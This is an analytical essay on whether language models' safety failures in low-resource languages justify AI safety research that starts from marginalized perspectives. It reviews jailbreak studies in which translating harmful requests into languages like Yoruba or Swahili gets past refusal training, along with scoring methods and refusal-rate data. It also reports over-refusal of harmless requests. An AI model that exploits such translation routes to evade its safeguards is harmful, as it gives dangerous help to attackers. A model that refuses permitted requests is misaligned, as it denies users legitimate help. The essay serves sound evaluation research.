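# Do safety failures in low-resource languages support starting AI safety research from the margins?

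## The finding and the argument built on it

Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to refuse requests for help with violence, fraud and other serious harm. Most of this training, and most of the testing that checks whether it worked, is in English. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, answered many harmful requests in low-resource languages that it refused in English. A low-resource language has little digital text to train on, however many people speak it. Other groups reported similar results soon after.

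The problem has persisted since GPT-4. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* and concluded that safety training in English does not transfer reliably to other languages. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reported in a July 2026 issue brief that developers still seldom do safety training outside English, and that when they do, they use only a handful of high-resource languages (*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Most multilingual safety benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

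Engineers can treat the language failures as a fault to repair, but some writers draw a larger lesson from them. *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (Harding, 1993) defends standpoint theory, a line of feminist philosophy which holds that research starting from marginalized people's lives can uncover errors that a dominant group's researchers overlook. If these failures are an example of this, AI safety researchers have a reason to draw some of their questions from those lives, even if they care only about making models safe.

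### How a model learns to refuse

GPT models usually go through two stages of training, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text from the internet. That text is mostly English, but it includes many other languages, and a model that gets good at predicting Bengali sentences picks up a working command of Bengali along the way. Almost nothing in this stage teaches the model to turn anyone down. (OpenAI did filter some erotic text out of GPT-4's pretraining data, but removing material is different from teaching a refusal.)

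Refusals come from the second stage, which uses far less data. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), the safety document that accompanied the model, describes the steps. Human trainers wrote examples of how the model should respond to given inputs, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 to imitate them. Trainers also ranked several of the model's outputs from best to worst. OpenAI used these rankings to train a separate reward model to predict which response the average trainer would prefer, then adjusted GPT-4 by reinforcement learning so that its responses scored higher. GPT-4 learned to refuse because OpenAI told its contractors to reward refusals of certain classes of request. An early version refused innocuous requests too, so OpenAI had its models rewrite forbidden requests into harmless ones that stayed as close as possible to the originals, and checked that GPT-4 did not refuse those.

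The result is a boundary fitted to examples, most of them in English. OpenAI also designed and tested its safety measures mostly in English, from what it called a US-centric point of view. It was not obvious in advance how the boundary would behave in other languages. A model might represent a request in Bengali much as it represents the same request in English, and then a refusal learned in English would carry over. OpenAI noted some evidence that its measures could generalize this way, but added that they "have not been robustly tested for multilingual performance".

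### What makes a language low-resource

Whether a language is classed as low-resource has little to do with how many people speak it. Bengali has about 230 million native speakers, but researchers commonly class it as low-resource because it has so little digital data. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, separate three shortages that the label tends to conflate.

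Data scarcity is a shortage of text for pretraining and the later training stage. Researchers typically gauge it by a language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, or by its number of Wikipedia articles. Evaluation scarcity is the absence of benchmarks designed for the language. Institutional scarcity is a shortage of research infrastructure and data labelers, and a lack of community representation among the people who build the tests.

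A language can suffer from one of these and much less from another. Bengali is short of data, yet it is among the languages with the most safety tests written by native speakers, alongside Arabic and Indonesian. Mustafa and Wu observe that such coverage tends to appear where institutions have dedicated money and effort to it. The languages of Central Asia, the Indigenous languages of the Americas and those of much of sub-Saharan Africa have almost none. The shortage is also worse in safety than in neighboring fields. In Mustafa and Wu's review, 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks center on low-resource languages, compared with 9 of the 10 benchmarks that measure general ability. Some people evidently know how to collect test data in these languages, but they have mostly worked on something other than safety.

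Someone who blames data scarcity for the failure found in 2023 will expect more text or more safety examples to fix it. Evaluation scarcity does not explain why the model failed, but it may well explain why nobody noticed sooner. If the reason nobody noticed is institutional, and depends on who was in a position to write the tests and choose the questions, then the finding starts to look like an example of the kind of error that standpoint theory predicts.

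### The argument in five premises

Few authors state the argument from start to finish. The version here is a reconstruction, which joins claims from papers that each defend only some of them:

1. Models with safety training fail much more often in low-resource languages than in English.
2. English-centered testing missed this because of an assumption that its practitioners shared.
3. The failure shows a general weakness of safety training.
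4. Researchers found it by starting from a marginalized position.
5. The case is a fair guide to what more inquiry of this kind would find.

Conclusion: AI safety research should start some of its inquiry from the margins.

The word "some" keeps the conclusion modest. The conclusion requires only that research from the margins find enough that other research would miss to justify a share of the field's effort, not that it beat every other kind. The premises support even this conclusion without guaranteeing it, and the strength of that support depends on how well each premise holds up.

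Yong and colleagues supply premise 1 and parts of premises 2 and 3. They traced the failures to linguistic inequality in safety training data, warned that English-centric benchmarks "may give a false sense of security", and classed the result as mismatched generalization, meaning that a model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its safety training does not reach. This classification affects how widely the finding applies. If the fault is specific to particular languages, the remedy is more safety data in those languages, and researchers working on other parts of AI safety learn little from it. If the fault is in how refusals generalize, the failures in those languages are one instance of a wider problem.

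*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) complicates Premise 1, which had looked secure for a couple of years. In the paper's tests, 22 of 61 model configurations (models run with particular settings) were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages.

Part of premise 2 is documented, since testers did work mainly in English. The premise also claims that they missed the failure because of a shared assumption, presumably that refusals learned in English would carry over to other languages. This causal claim is harder to establish, since a shortage of time or money could have left the same gap. OpenAI's remark about multilingual testing is also evidence against the simplest version of the premise, that the developers had no idea there was anything to check.

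In premise 4, starting from the margins means taking research questions from the situation of marginalized people. It does not mean that their answers are always right or that only they can do the research. Whether a study fits the premise therefore depends on where its question came from, not on the nationality or mother tongue of whoever found the failure. In their 2023 paper, Yong and colleagues worried about the speakers of low-resource languages, around 1.2 billion people by the figure they cite, who use these models with weaker filters. They also worried about ill-intentioned people from elsewhere who could exploit the weakness. A study that started from the speakers' situation fits premise 4 much better than one that started from the attacker's.

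Premise 5 moves the argument from a single case to a policy. People cite the language failures because those failures turned out to matter, and a case chosen for its success is weak evidence of how often the same approach finds nothing.

The published work closest to the whole argument is *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* by Gaikwad (2026), an independent researcher in Bengaluru. It concerns red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model behave badly so that developers can fix the faults. Recent studies report that automated red-teaming finds more faults than human red-teaming and costs less. Gaikwad disputes the inference some readers draw from this, that the humans are becoming dispensable. Gaikwad argues that a benchmark's list of harms reflects the people who wrote it, which at present means a focus on English, US and UK law, and Western institutions. A test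 built from such a list rarely finds harms that the list omits. Automation cannot fix this, because searching the list more thoroughly cannot reveal that an entry is missing. Gaikwad concludes that the field needs evaluators whose circumstances differ from the developers'.

Gaikwad presents this case as methodological and separate from the goal of diversity, as the five-premise argument requires. Gaikwad also states, more plainly than most papers on either side of this debate, which results would count against the case. One is an automated attacker that works from an English-centric list of harms and still finds context-specific, non-Western harms as often as native evaluators do. Another is evidence that the harms English benchmarks miss are randomly distributed across languages and jurisdictions.

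Still, an evaluator from a different context need not be marginalized. One of Gaikwad's precedents comes from cryptography, where new kinds of attack came from researchers with backgrounds in areas the field had ruled out of scope. Gaikwad credits what those researchers knew, and the account doesn't depend on their belonging to an oppressed group. If the argument succeeds, it supports using outside testers in general. To support starting from the margins, it needs a further reason why marginalized people's situation in particular is a good place to look for errors.

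Standpoint theory offers that reason, and Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) apply the theory to AI evaluation, including red-teaming. They distinguish ethical reasons for including marginalized perspectives from reasons based on what researchers would learn. They do not discuss the language failures. Gaikwad does, but without using standpoint theory, so the full argument has to be reconstructed.

### The fairness argument is a different argument

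Many people who write about these failures make a simpler argument, that speakers of low-resource languages deserve the same protection as everyone else but get less, and that developers should fix this. Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), in *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*, call multilingual safety a matter of fairness and participation, and argue that the harms fall disproportionately on already marginalized communities. Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, tell policymakers that the gap between languages creates disparities in safety around the world. Lemofouet and colleagues report, for example, that a model working in Hausa, a West African language, presented toxic local products as safe for people.

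Anyone harmed by such advice has a grievance, regardless of what researchers can learn from the episode about their methods. The fairness argument needs something like premise 1 but not premises 3 to 5. Developers would still owe Hausa speakers a model that does not recommend toxic products even if the weakness were local to a few languages, an ordinary checklist would have caught it, and nothing about other cases could be predicted from this one. Premise 2 hardly matters here either, except for apportioning blame.

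The two arguments also support different demands. A company could in principle provide equal protection from its head office, by producing refusal examples in two hundred languages and checking that they work. The research agenda would not change, because the company's own staff would still decide what to look for, and a defender of the five-premise argument would expect them to keep missing things. Banerjee and colleagues want equal refusal rates, but they also want local communities to take part in defining harm. On that point, the fairness literature and the argument about method support much the same practice for different reasons.

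Developers also have a self-interested reason to test in more languages, even if they don't care about fairness or philosophy. Yong and colleagues stressed that poor coverage of these languages used to hurt mainly their speakers but now endangers everyone, because anyone can exploit the weakness. But developers could test in more languages while keeping the same categories of harm and the same people choosing the questions. The language failures support changing where inquiry starts only if they show that starting from the speakers' situation turns up faults that a well-funded search from the center would have missed.

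## What it means to start inquiry from marginalized lives

Harding explains how a careful, well-funded research community can still miss an error for decades. She begins with a kind of bias that she grants scientists are fairly good at removing. Suppose the staff of one laboratory hope for a certain result and unintentionally read their data that way. A second laboratory, whose staff have no such hopes, repeats the experiment and reports a different result. Both studied the same phenomenon, so the difference probably comes from the observers, and someone can look for the bias. Harding admits in a footnote that this account idealizes the history of science, which includes fraud and carelessness.

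Repetition reveals a bias only when the observers don't all share it. If both laboratories share an assumption, their reports agree, and everyone takes this as confirmation. Similarly, weighing a parcel ten times on a scale that reads 200 grams heavy gives ten closely matching readings, all of them wrong. Harding's central complaint is that scientific method has no procedure for finding assumptions that all observers share, and doesn't encourage researchers to seek out observers whose beliefs differ from their own. Someone may still challenge such an assumption, but nothing in the method leads them to.

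Stricter testing doesn't solve the problem, because an assumption can get in before the testing starts. Philosophers of science traditionally separate the context of discovery, in which researchers choose problems, define concepts and think up hypotheses, from the context of justification, in which they test those hypotheses. On the conventional view, only the testing has rules, so an assumption built into the choice of problem can survive even a rigorous test. Harding thinks it implausible that critics will notice such an assumption if everyone considered qualified to criticize the work benefits from it.

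Harding turns to marginalized people because they tend to be the ones who run into the assumption. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* quotes an example by Terri Elliot. One visitor walks up to a building and sees the entrance, while another, who uses a wheelchair, sees a stack of stairs and no ramp. The architect's colleagues could inspect the building repeatedly and agree that it has an entrance.

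Harding's main example comes from the sociologist Dorothy Smith. Women do most of the work of feeding, cleaning and caring for other people, which frees men in ruling groups for abstract work. The better the women do it, the less those men notice it as work, and it comes to seem natural. Even many Marxists, who had a theory of labor, left it out of their accounts of the working class. A researcher who starts from these women's daily lives will ask why these jobs fall to women and what follows for the economy, the state and the family, and the answers are about men's lives as much as women's.

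Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, traces the advantage to evidence, friction and incentives. People whom society pushes into demeaning roles can see that they are being pushed, which is evidence that the roles are not natural. They also experience what Tilton calls friction, a clash between the stereotypes about them and what they know of themselves. And because the arrangement harms them, they have an incentive to spend time working out what is wrong with it. People who benefit from the same arrangement get much less of this evidence, friction and incentive from daily life.

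Harding calls the resulting standard "strong objectivity". It requires a research community to study itself as critically as it studies its subject matter, and to look for the social causes of the beliefs it considers true as well as of those it has given up. In her view, the most critical self-study is possible only from the perspective of people the community has marginalized, so a community that wants objectivity has to start some of its research there.

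AI developers can adopt Harding's method of starting from marginalized lives without accepting her views on neutrality. Harding considers a critic who would add the method to the list of good research practices but keep value-neutral results as the ideal. She rejects this, partly because she doubts that any results can be value-neutral, and partly because it seems odd to reorganize social life, as the method requires, in pursuit of neutrality. In *Objectivity for Sciences from Below*, she also presents strong objectivity as an inherently political project. But the argument about language failures depends only on the method, because a model that answers a request its developer trained it to refuse has failed by the developer's own standard, whether or not results can be value-neutral.

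### The limits Harding sets

Harding says that standpoint theory takes its problems and research agendas from marginalized lives, not its solutions, and that readers often misunderstand this. The answers may lie elsewhere, for instance in what people at the center believe and do when they make policy. A Bengali speaker who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot has found a problem, but the developer's engineers are probably better placed to find what in the training caused it.

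Starting inquiry from marginalized lives can expose an error without supplying the right theory, as in a case from anthropology that Wylie (2012) describes in *Feminist Philosophy of Science*. Theories of human evolution had long assumed that the demands of men's hunting shaped the species. Ethnographers who looked at what women did in foraging societies found that in several kinds of region the women's foraging supplied as much as 70 percent of the group's diet. They also found that records counted small game as hunted if a man caught it and as gathered if a woman did. Some researchers then proposed that women's foraging had driven human evolution instead. Within a decade, feminist critics had shown that this theory was as problematic as the one it was meant to replace.

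Harding also calls starting from marginalized lives necessary but not sufficient for maximizing objectivity. It isn't sufficient because people can do poor research from any starting point. Her claim that it is necessary is harder to reconcile with her remark that researchers sometimes challenge a shared assumption by luck. Perhaps she is best read as saying that a community needs this starting point to find mistaken shared assumptions systematically. The modest conclusion about AI safety doesn't require this starting point to be necessary.

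The researcher doesn't have to be marginalized either. Harding points out that Hegel was not a slave, though he argued that the relation between master and slave is easier to understand from the slave's side. Marx, Engels and Lukács started from the labor of industrial workers without doing that labor themselves. But Harding requires outsiders to listen attentively, learn the group's history and hopes, and examine both the institutions that disadvantage it and their own part in those institutions. Reading a few interviews and going back to the old list of questions is not enough. Outsiders also can't pick one life as the model, because marginalized people's situations differ and often conflict.

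### Four theses, of which the AI argument needs mainly one

"Standpoint theory" covers several claims, and a person can accept some of them without the others. Tilton separates four, which rely on the difference between a social position, which everyone has without effort, and a standpoint, a critical understanding of a social hierarchy that people have to work for. Paciscopi reports in *Epistemic Injustice and Standpoint Theory* that the philosopher Briana Toole compares this work to the training that makes someone an expert in a field.

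| Thesis | Content | What the AI argument needs |
|---|---|---|
| Situated knowledge | What people know is partial and depends on their history, their values and the concepts they have | Enough to explain how a whole field could share an assumption |
| Inversion | Marginalized people have an advantage as knowers in some important respects, such as better evidence or stronger incentives | A modest version, on which their situation is a good source of questions |
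| Achievement | Marginalization alone does not give anyone a standpoint, which takes work | Very little, though it warns against treating identity as expertise |
| Methodological imperative | At least some inquiry should start from marginalized people's lives, because those lives provide resources for investigating society more accurately | Nearly all of it, applied to AI safety |

The conclusion of the five-premise argument is the methodological imperative, applied only to AI safety research. A developer could follow it without being sure that speakers of low-resource languages know more than anyone else about how models behave. The developer would only need to believe that questions drawn from those speakers' situation will reveal faults that its usual questions miss. That belief relies partly on the inversion thesis, because otherwise there would be no reason to start from their situation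 rather than another.

Tilton's imperative is about the structure of society, and refusal training is a piece of engineering, so it is unclear whether the method applies there. Tilton deliberately leaves open where marginality helps and treats this as an empirical question. Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, similarly argues that some social positions and standpoints give an advantage for particular projects, but that nobody can tell in advance which ones. Showing that the method works for AI safety therefore requires actual cases, not just philosophical argument.

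Some critics think the theses contradict each other. Helen Longino and Susan Hekman have objected that if all knowledge comes from some social position, nobody has neutral ground from which to rank one standpoint above another. Philosophers who defend the theory, such as Rebecca Kukla and Kristina Rolin, answer that standards of justification can depend on context and still be useful for judging claims. The AI case avoids much of this difficulty because developers and their critics can both count how often a model declines a harmful request, though they may disagree about which requests are harmful.

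### Whether outsiders can do it

Some standpoint theorists appear to think that only marginalized people can reach the relevant standpoint. If they are right, Harding's use of Hegel fails. Tilton finds the claim stated most plainly by Sharon Crasnow, who wrote in 2008 that marginalization is necessary but not sufficient for the advantage. Tilton also finds it in Patricia Hill Collins, who described the angle of vision that grows out of Black women's shared experience as "unavailable to others".

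Tilton sets out where this leads:

1. Only people in a marginalized social position can achieve the corresponding standpoint.
2. People without that standpoint face strong limits on what they can know, on matters of real importance.
3. Therefore, socially dominant people face such limits.

Tilton calls the conclusion the strong epistemic disadvantage thesis and argues that it is false. Her main evidence is a comparison of two white feminists from the 1970s. Susan Brownmiller's 1975 book on rape showed how rape works as a means of social control, but it also relied on the myth that Black men are especially likely to commit it, as Angela Davis pointed out. Being white did not make this mistake inevitable, since Gerda Lerner, who was also white, had criticized the myth in print in 1972.

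One counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what people cannot do, but it is weak evidence of how often they manage it. Lerner herself credits Black women with having seen very clearly, and early, how the myth worked. As an outsider, she seems to have learned from marginalized people's experience, as Harding recommends, more than she worked things out alone.

Tilton's other objection is political. If dominant groups cannot know better, nobody can blame them for their ignorance, whereas philosophers such as Charles Mills have argued that these groups keep themselves ignorant because it suits them. The people who suffer oppression would also have to do all the work of explaining it. These are reasons to hope that the thesis is false, but they are weaker evidence against it than Lerner's example.

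Collins's view may also be milder than the quotation suggests. In the same book, she rejects the idea that only Black women can produce Black feminist thought as "inherently separatist", and Tilton cannot see how this fits with the quoted claim. Harding quotes a passage in which Collins asks for a collaborative enterprise, with Black women at the center and other groups contributing.

Tilton herself thinks anyone can reach a marginalized standpoint, by degrees and with effort, though marginalized people start with a considerable advantage. She cites Mariana Ortega's warning about white feminists who read and cite women of color, mean well, and still describe them wrongly. For an AI developer, the case for starting from marginalized lives holds on either view, but the dispute affects who could do the work. If Crasnow is right, the developer could not reach the standpoint without marginalized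 researchers. If Tilton is right, its existing staff could start from the situation of Hausa speakers, but they would do it badly without those speakers' help.

### Hiring, deference and more careful science

Hiring a more diverse staff can improve research for reasons that have little to do with standpoint theory. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, review studies in which members of socially mixed groups exchanged information more thoroughly, prepared better for disagreement and felt less pressure to conform. But they distinguish belonging to a marginalized group from holding a standpoint, which on their account requires critical inquiry with members of the group. For example, hiring an engineer who grew up speaking Hausa to run test items translated from English makes the staff more diverse but doesn't change the research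 questions.

Starting inquiry from marginalized lives doesn't mean deferring to whoever is marginalized. *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* (2024), a Cardiff University blog post about how to gather evidence on oppression, treats social position as a rough proxy for what helps, which is relevant experience, a motive to investigate, and contact with other people who know about the matter. A researcher who knows only the social position of two informants should ask the oppressed one, because that will give the right answer more often. If the researcher then learns that one member of an oppressed group has suffered discrimination and another has escaped it, this difference counts for more than their shared membership. Even then, the writers say, their method falls short of complete deference. Harding's version asks for even less, since a question that comes from someone's life can have an answer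 that surprises them.

Harding's view is hardest to distinguish from what she calls spontaneous feminist empiricism. Many feminist biologists and social scientists of the 1970s and 1980s thought they were just doing more carefully what any good scientist should do. On this view, sexist results come from bad science, and the cure is to apply existing methods more rigorously. Harding sees that this appeals to people because it lets them accept feminist findings without feeling disloyal to their training. She agrees that carelessness explains part of the problem, but points out that if no good scientist would produce sexist results, then there were no good scientists before the feminists came along.

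The two views also differ over what social movements do for science. The empiricists compared the women's movement to the boy in the story of the Emperor's clothes, who lets everyone else see what was in front of them. Harding agrees with the comparison but doesn't think researchers should wait for a movement to show them what they have missed. Their method can include looking from the places where such movements start.

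An engineer who shared the empiricists' outlook would tell AI developers to run their existing safety tests with more items, better translations and tighter quality control. This advice suits errors that the existing procedure would have found if carried out perfectly, since the remedy for those is more care or more money. Harding's advice applies when even a perfect run would have missed the error, because someone then has to change the questions.

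### A test case from psychiatry

Research on electroconvulsive therapy (ECT) shows how hard that can be to decide. Doctors pass an electric current through an anesthetized patient's brain to cause a brief seizure, mostly as a treatment for severe depression. Around 11,000 people a year were receiving ECT in England in 2003. Psychiatric patients are marginalized in a way that matters for research, because others often treat what they say as a symptom.

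Rose and colleagues (2003), in *Patients' perspectives on electroconvulsive therapy*, reviewed patients' reports of the treatment's benefits and of memory loss. The reviewers had used mental health services themselves, and they included testimony and unpublished reports that such reviews normally leave out. They found 26 studies by clinicians and nine reports of work that patients had done or helped with. At least a third of patients reported persistent memory loss, according to the BMJ's press notice, *Many patients are not satisfied with electroconvulsive therapy* (2003). The Royal College of Psychiatrists said at the time that over 80 percent of patients were satisfied and that memory loss was not clinically important.

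A questionnaire on what patients and their relatives knew about ECT also contained an assumption about memory, which Andrade (2007) criticized in *Patients and electroconvulsive therapy*. One item said that the treatment leads to permanent memory loss, and respondents had to disagree to get the point. A patient who had permanently lost memories, and said so, would have been scored as ignorant. Other hospitals could have repeated the survey and obtained the same result without detecting the assumption, because it was in the scoring key.

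Hiring a former patient to hand out the questionnaire would not have fixed this, because the scores would have been the same. The reviewers did not simply defer to patients either. They compared 35 studies, and deference would have been difficult because patients disagree. In *Patients', Carers', and the Public's Perspectives on Electroconvulsive Therapy*, Griffiths and O'Neill-Kerr (2019) concluded that most people who have had ECT view it positively and that many report no memory loss. Both findings are compatible with persistent memory loss in a third of patients, but they make it hard to identify a single patients' view.

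The empiricist can better reply that one doesn't need standpoint theory to recognize a bad questionnaire as bad science. Andrade, a psychiatrist, objected to the scoring key on ordinary scientific grounds and cited clinical studies in which researchers had measured memory problems two months and six months after treatment. Clinicians could evidently find the memory loss with their own methods.

Harding's defenders can answer that clinicians kept leaving out patients' views. *A Survey of 1144 ECT Recipients, Family Members and Friends* gives several examples. Before 1986, four placebo-controlled studies found that ECT reduced depression more than placebo did, by psychiatrists' ratings. In three of them, the researchers also asked patients to rate the effect. Two found no difference between ECT and placebo on the patients' ratings, and the third never reported those ratings. A Royal College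 questionnaire for patients in 2009, six years after the review, had no question about whether the treatment worked. A later one included a question about whether ECT had helped, and 77 percent said yes, but there was no option to say that ECT had made things worse.

Our judgment of the case depends partly on how we describe the existing procedure. Perfect execution would have hidden the problem if the procedure was to give patients the standard questionnaire, but revealed it if the procedure was to find out what the treatment does to patients. The second description gives clinicians too much credit, because their instruments didn't serve that aim. It seems fairer to judge a method by what its practitioners did. On that basis, starting from the patients' perspective helped correct the Royal College's statement about memory, although clinicians already had some of the evidence.

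### What a supporting case has to show

A success story supports Harding's method only if it has the following parts.

1. A shared assumption. Nearly everyone in the field must have relied on it when they chose their questions or built their tests, and their published methods should show this. A gap that people knew about and could not afford to fill is a different kind of failure. In psychiatry the assumption about memory was common enough to get into official advice and a scoring key, but Andrade's letter shows that some psychiatrists did not share it.

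2. An error that the assumption hid. People who reject standpoint theory should be able to recognize it as an error, by standards they already accept. It must also be the sort of error that would have survived more repetitions of the same work. If a larger sample would have exposed it, the spontaneous empiricist has the better explanation.

3. A marginal starting point that did the exposing. The question must have come from the situation of people whom the assumption served badly, and its origin must have made a difference to what the researchers found or how soon they found it. It isn't enough that marginalized people benefit from the correction. If researchers with no interest in those people's situation were about to find the same error by another route, the case shows that the method can work, but gives the field little reason to change where it looks.

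## How much more often safety training fails in low-resource languages

The best-known figures for Premise 1 are out of date. According to the review by Lemofouet and colleagues, Yong and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 answered about 79 percent of their harmful test requests when they combined several low-resource languages, compared with less than 15 percent for high-resource languages. A request counted toward the 79 percent if GPT-4 answered it in any one of the low-resource languages, so the rate for each language was lower. For one language it was 43 percent, and another group soon had trouble reproducing that 43 percent result.

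### What counts as a failure

In *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) studied jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to do what its safety training should prevent. They gave GPT-4 a request that Yong and colleagues had published as an example, in the same language. The answer began much like the published one, and at first the replication looked like a success, according to the team's blog post *How to evaluate jailbreak methods* (Bowen, Emmons and colleagues, 2024). But Yong and colleagues had printed only the beginning of the answer they received. When Souly's team read GPT-4's answers to the end, they were mostly vacuous or incoherent, and the answer to the published example contained nothing that would help anyone carry out the request.

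Many researchers had been counting a jailbreak as successful whenever the model didn't explicitly refuse. Souly and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, StrongREJECT. An AI judge records whether the model refused (1 for yes, 0 for no) and rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Suppose a model refuses none of 100 harmful requests, but its answers are so poor that they average 0.1 for both specificity and convincingness. A tally of non-refusals counts each refusal as 0 and each answer as 1, so it gives a failure rate of 100 percent. StrongREJECT also scores a refusal as 0, but the average score for these answers is (1 − 0) × (0.1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.1.

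Souly and colleagues then checked which kind of measure agrees with people. Five paid labelers rated 1,361 answers to harmful requests that the team got using 17 jailbreaks, including translation into low-resource languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, a program that searched the answers for standard refusal phrases overstated their harmfulness by 0.48 on average, while StrongREJECT overstated it by 0.01.

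The team also found that the answers were probably worthless because jailbreaks make models less capable. They ran 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training. Since Dolphin answers harmful requests without a jailbreak, one that makes its answers worse must be reducing its ability. Most of the jailbreaks did this, and those that worked best against safety-trained models tended to reduce it most. Nearly all of them also lowered GPT-4o's scores on ordinary, harmless exam questions. Bowen and colleagues class translation among the "empty" jailbreaks, which get past the refusal but leave the model unable to help much.

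In another study of GPT-4, *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) machine-translated harmful requests into high-resource and low-resource languages, translated the answers back into English, and had GPT-4 sort them into harmful, harmless and irrelevant. Averaging their results for the low-resource languages gives 74 percent relevant answers, of which about 30 percent were harmful. (The paper's introduction gives 80 and 35 percent.) Out of 100 requests, GPT-4 therefore gave about 26 irrelevant answers, 22 harmful ones and 52 refusals. In the high-resource languages, almost every answer was relevant and at most 2 percent were harmful. Counting every non-refusal as a safety failure would more than double the failure rate in low-resource languages, but harmful answers alone were still much more common there than in high-resource languages.

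*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) studied people who encounter harmful content unintentionally. ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to less than 1 percent of the test requests in English. Speakers of low-resource languages were about three times as likely to encounter harmful content as speakers of high-resource languages.

Souly and colleagues' objection is strong if the question is how much help a malicious person could get by switching languages. It matters less for Premise 1, which is about whether training that makes a model refuse in English also makes it refuse in other languages, because a worthless answer to a dangerous request still isn't a refusal. But the objection does affect the premise when the model didn't understand the request. A model can't be expected to refuse something it hasn't understood, so counting those cases as failures of safety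 training measures the model's poor command of the language instead.

StrongREJECT also measures what an attacker would gain. A vague or wrong answer can harm a Hausa speaker who asks whether a local product is safe, but a vague answer would get a low score.

### Refusal rates in 23 languages

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models that anyone can download and run. They grouped 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl, a web archive. High-resource languages each make up more than 1 percent of the archive, medium-resource languages between 0.1 and 1 percent, and low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) less than 0.1 percent. They gave each model 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in every language, and used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the model had refused.

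| Model | Harmful requests refused, by language group (high / medium / low) | Harmless requests refused, by language group (high / medium / low) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% / 74.4% / 28.8% | 0.9% / 2.5% / 13.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% / 92.5% / 70.3% | 1.7% / 1.6% / 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% / 69.8% / 32.5% | 0.6% / 1.1% / 5.9% |
| Average | 87.9% / 78.9% / 43.9% | 1.1% / 1.7% / 9.8% |

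On average, the models failed to refuse 12 percent of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 56 percent in low-resource ones, more than four times as many. Most of the increase comes between the medium- and low-resource groups, so a test that stopped at languages like Hindi, Korean and Arabic would have shown a fairly modest problem.

The harmless requests serve as a control, because a model could refuse 100 percent of harmful requests simply by refusing everything. A model that doesn't understand the language might also refuse more or less at random, in which case it would refuse harmful and harmless requests about equally often. In the low-resource languages, the models refused 43.9 percent of the harmful requests and 9.8 percent of the harmless ones, so they still distinguished between the two. They did so much less reliably than in high-resource languages, where they refused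 87.9 percent of the harmful requests and about 1 percent of the harmless ones.

In some cases the difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests nearly disappeared. Qwen refused 43.5 percent of harmful requests in Yoruba, its highest rate in any of the six low-resource languages, but it also refused 39.8 percent of harmless ones. In another language it refused harmless requests slightly more often than harmful ones (5.4 against 4.4 percent). Yoruba is an outlier for over-refusal. Without it, the group's average refusal rate for harmless requests falls to 6.5 percent, while the rate for harmful requests stays at 43.9 percent.

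The control doesn't show that the answers were useful. A garbled reply doesn't count as a refusal, whether the request was for a recipe or a weapon, so a model that responds badly to everything could still have a low refusal rate on harmless requests. Aziz and colleagues also cut each answer off after 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is about a paragraph of English. Souly's team had found that the opening of an answer can look much more dangerous than the whole. The cutoff probably matters less for the refusal rates, since models usually refuse at the start.

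The automated judge somewhat overcounted refusals in low-resource languages. Aziz and colleagues had people check 600 of the answers in these languages, and the human reviewers agreed with the judge on 92.5 percent. In 32 of the 45 disagreements, the judge had called an answer a refusal and the reviewers had not. The real refusal rate in these languages is therefore probably a little lower than 43.9 percent. The check covered only low-resource languages, so we can't tell from it whether the judge inflated the English figures too.

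Translation is another possible source of error, because Google Translate produced the non-English requests. If a harmful request becomes harmless in translation, answering it is not a safety failure. Zhang and colleagues found such cases in MultiJail, a widely used test set, including a request about hot-wiring a car that had become one about warming a car. Native speakers rated 945 of MultiJail's translations and found noticeable problems in 11 percent.

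Translation quality probably doesn't explain much of the gap, though. In Zhang and colleagues' data, it accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in how much harder particular requests were to handle safely in another language than in English. Aziz and colleagues translated their requests back into English and found them close to the originals on an automatic measure of similarity.

The three models refused even less on IndoSafety, a set of requests in Indonesian and three regional languages that native speakers wrote or edited. They refused 6, 15 and 16 percent of the harmful requests. These figures don't establish an 80-point gap with English, because Aziz and colleagues give no English rate for the same requests, and some of the requests concern misleading information, where a good answer might correct the user instead of refusing.

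*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) measures both refusal and the usefulness of harmful answers, though on different sets of requests. It tests Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in English and 11 other languages. One of the two models refused 94 percent of harmful requests in English and 74 percent in Turkish. Its StrongREJECT score, which measures usable harmful content, rose by less, from 1.5 percent of the maximum in English to 8.0 percent in Turkish.

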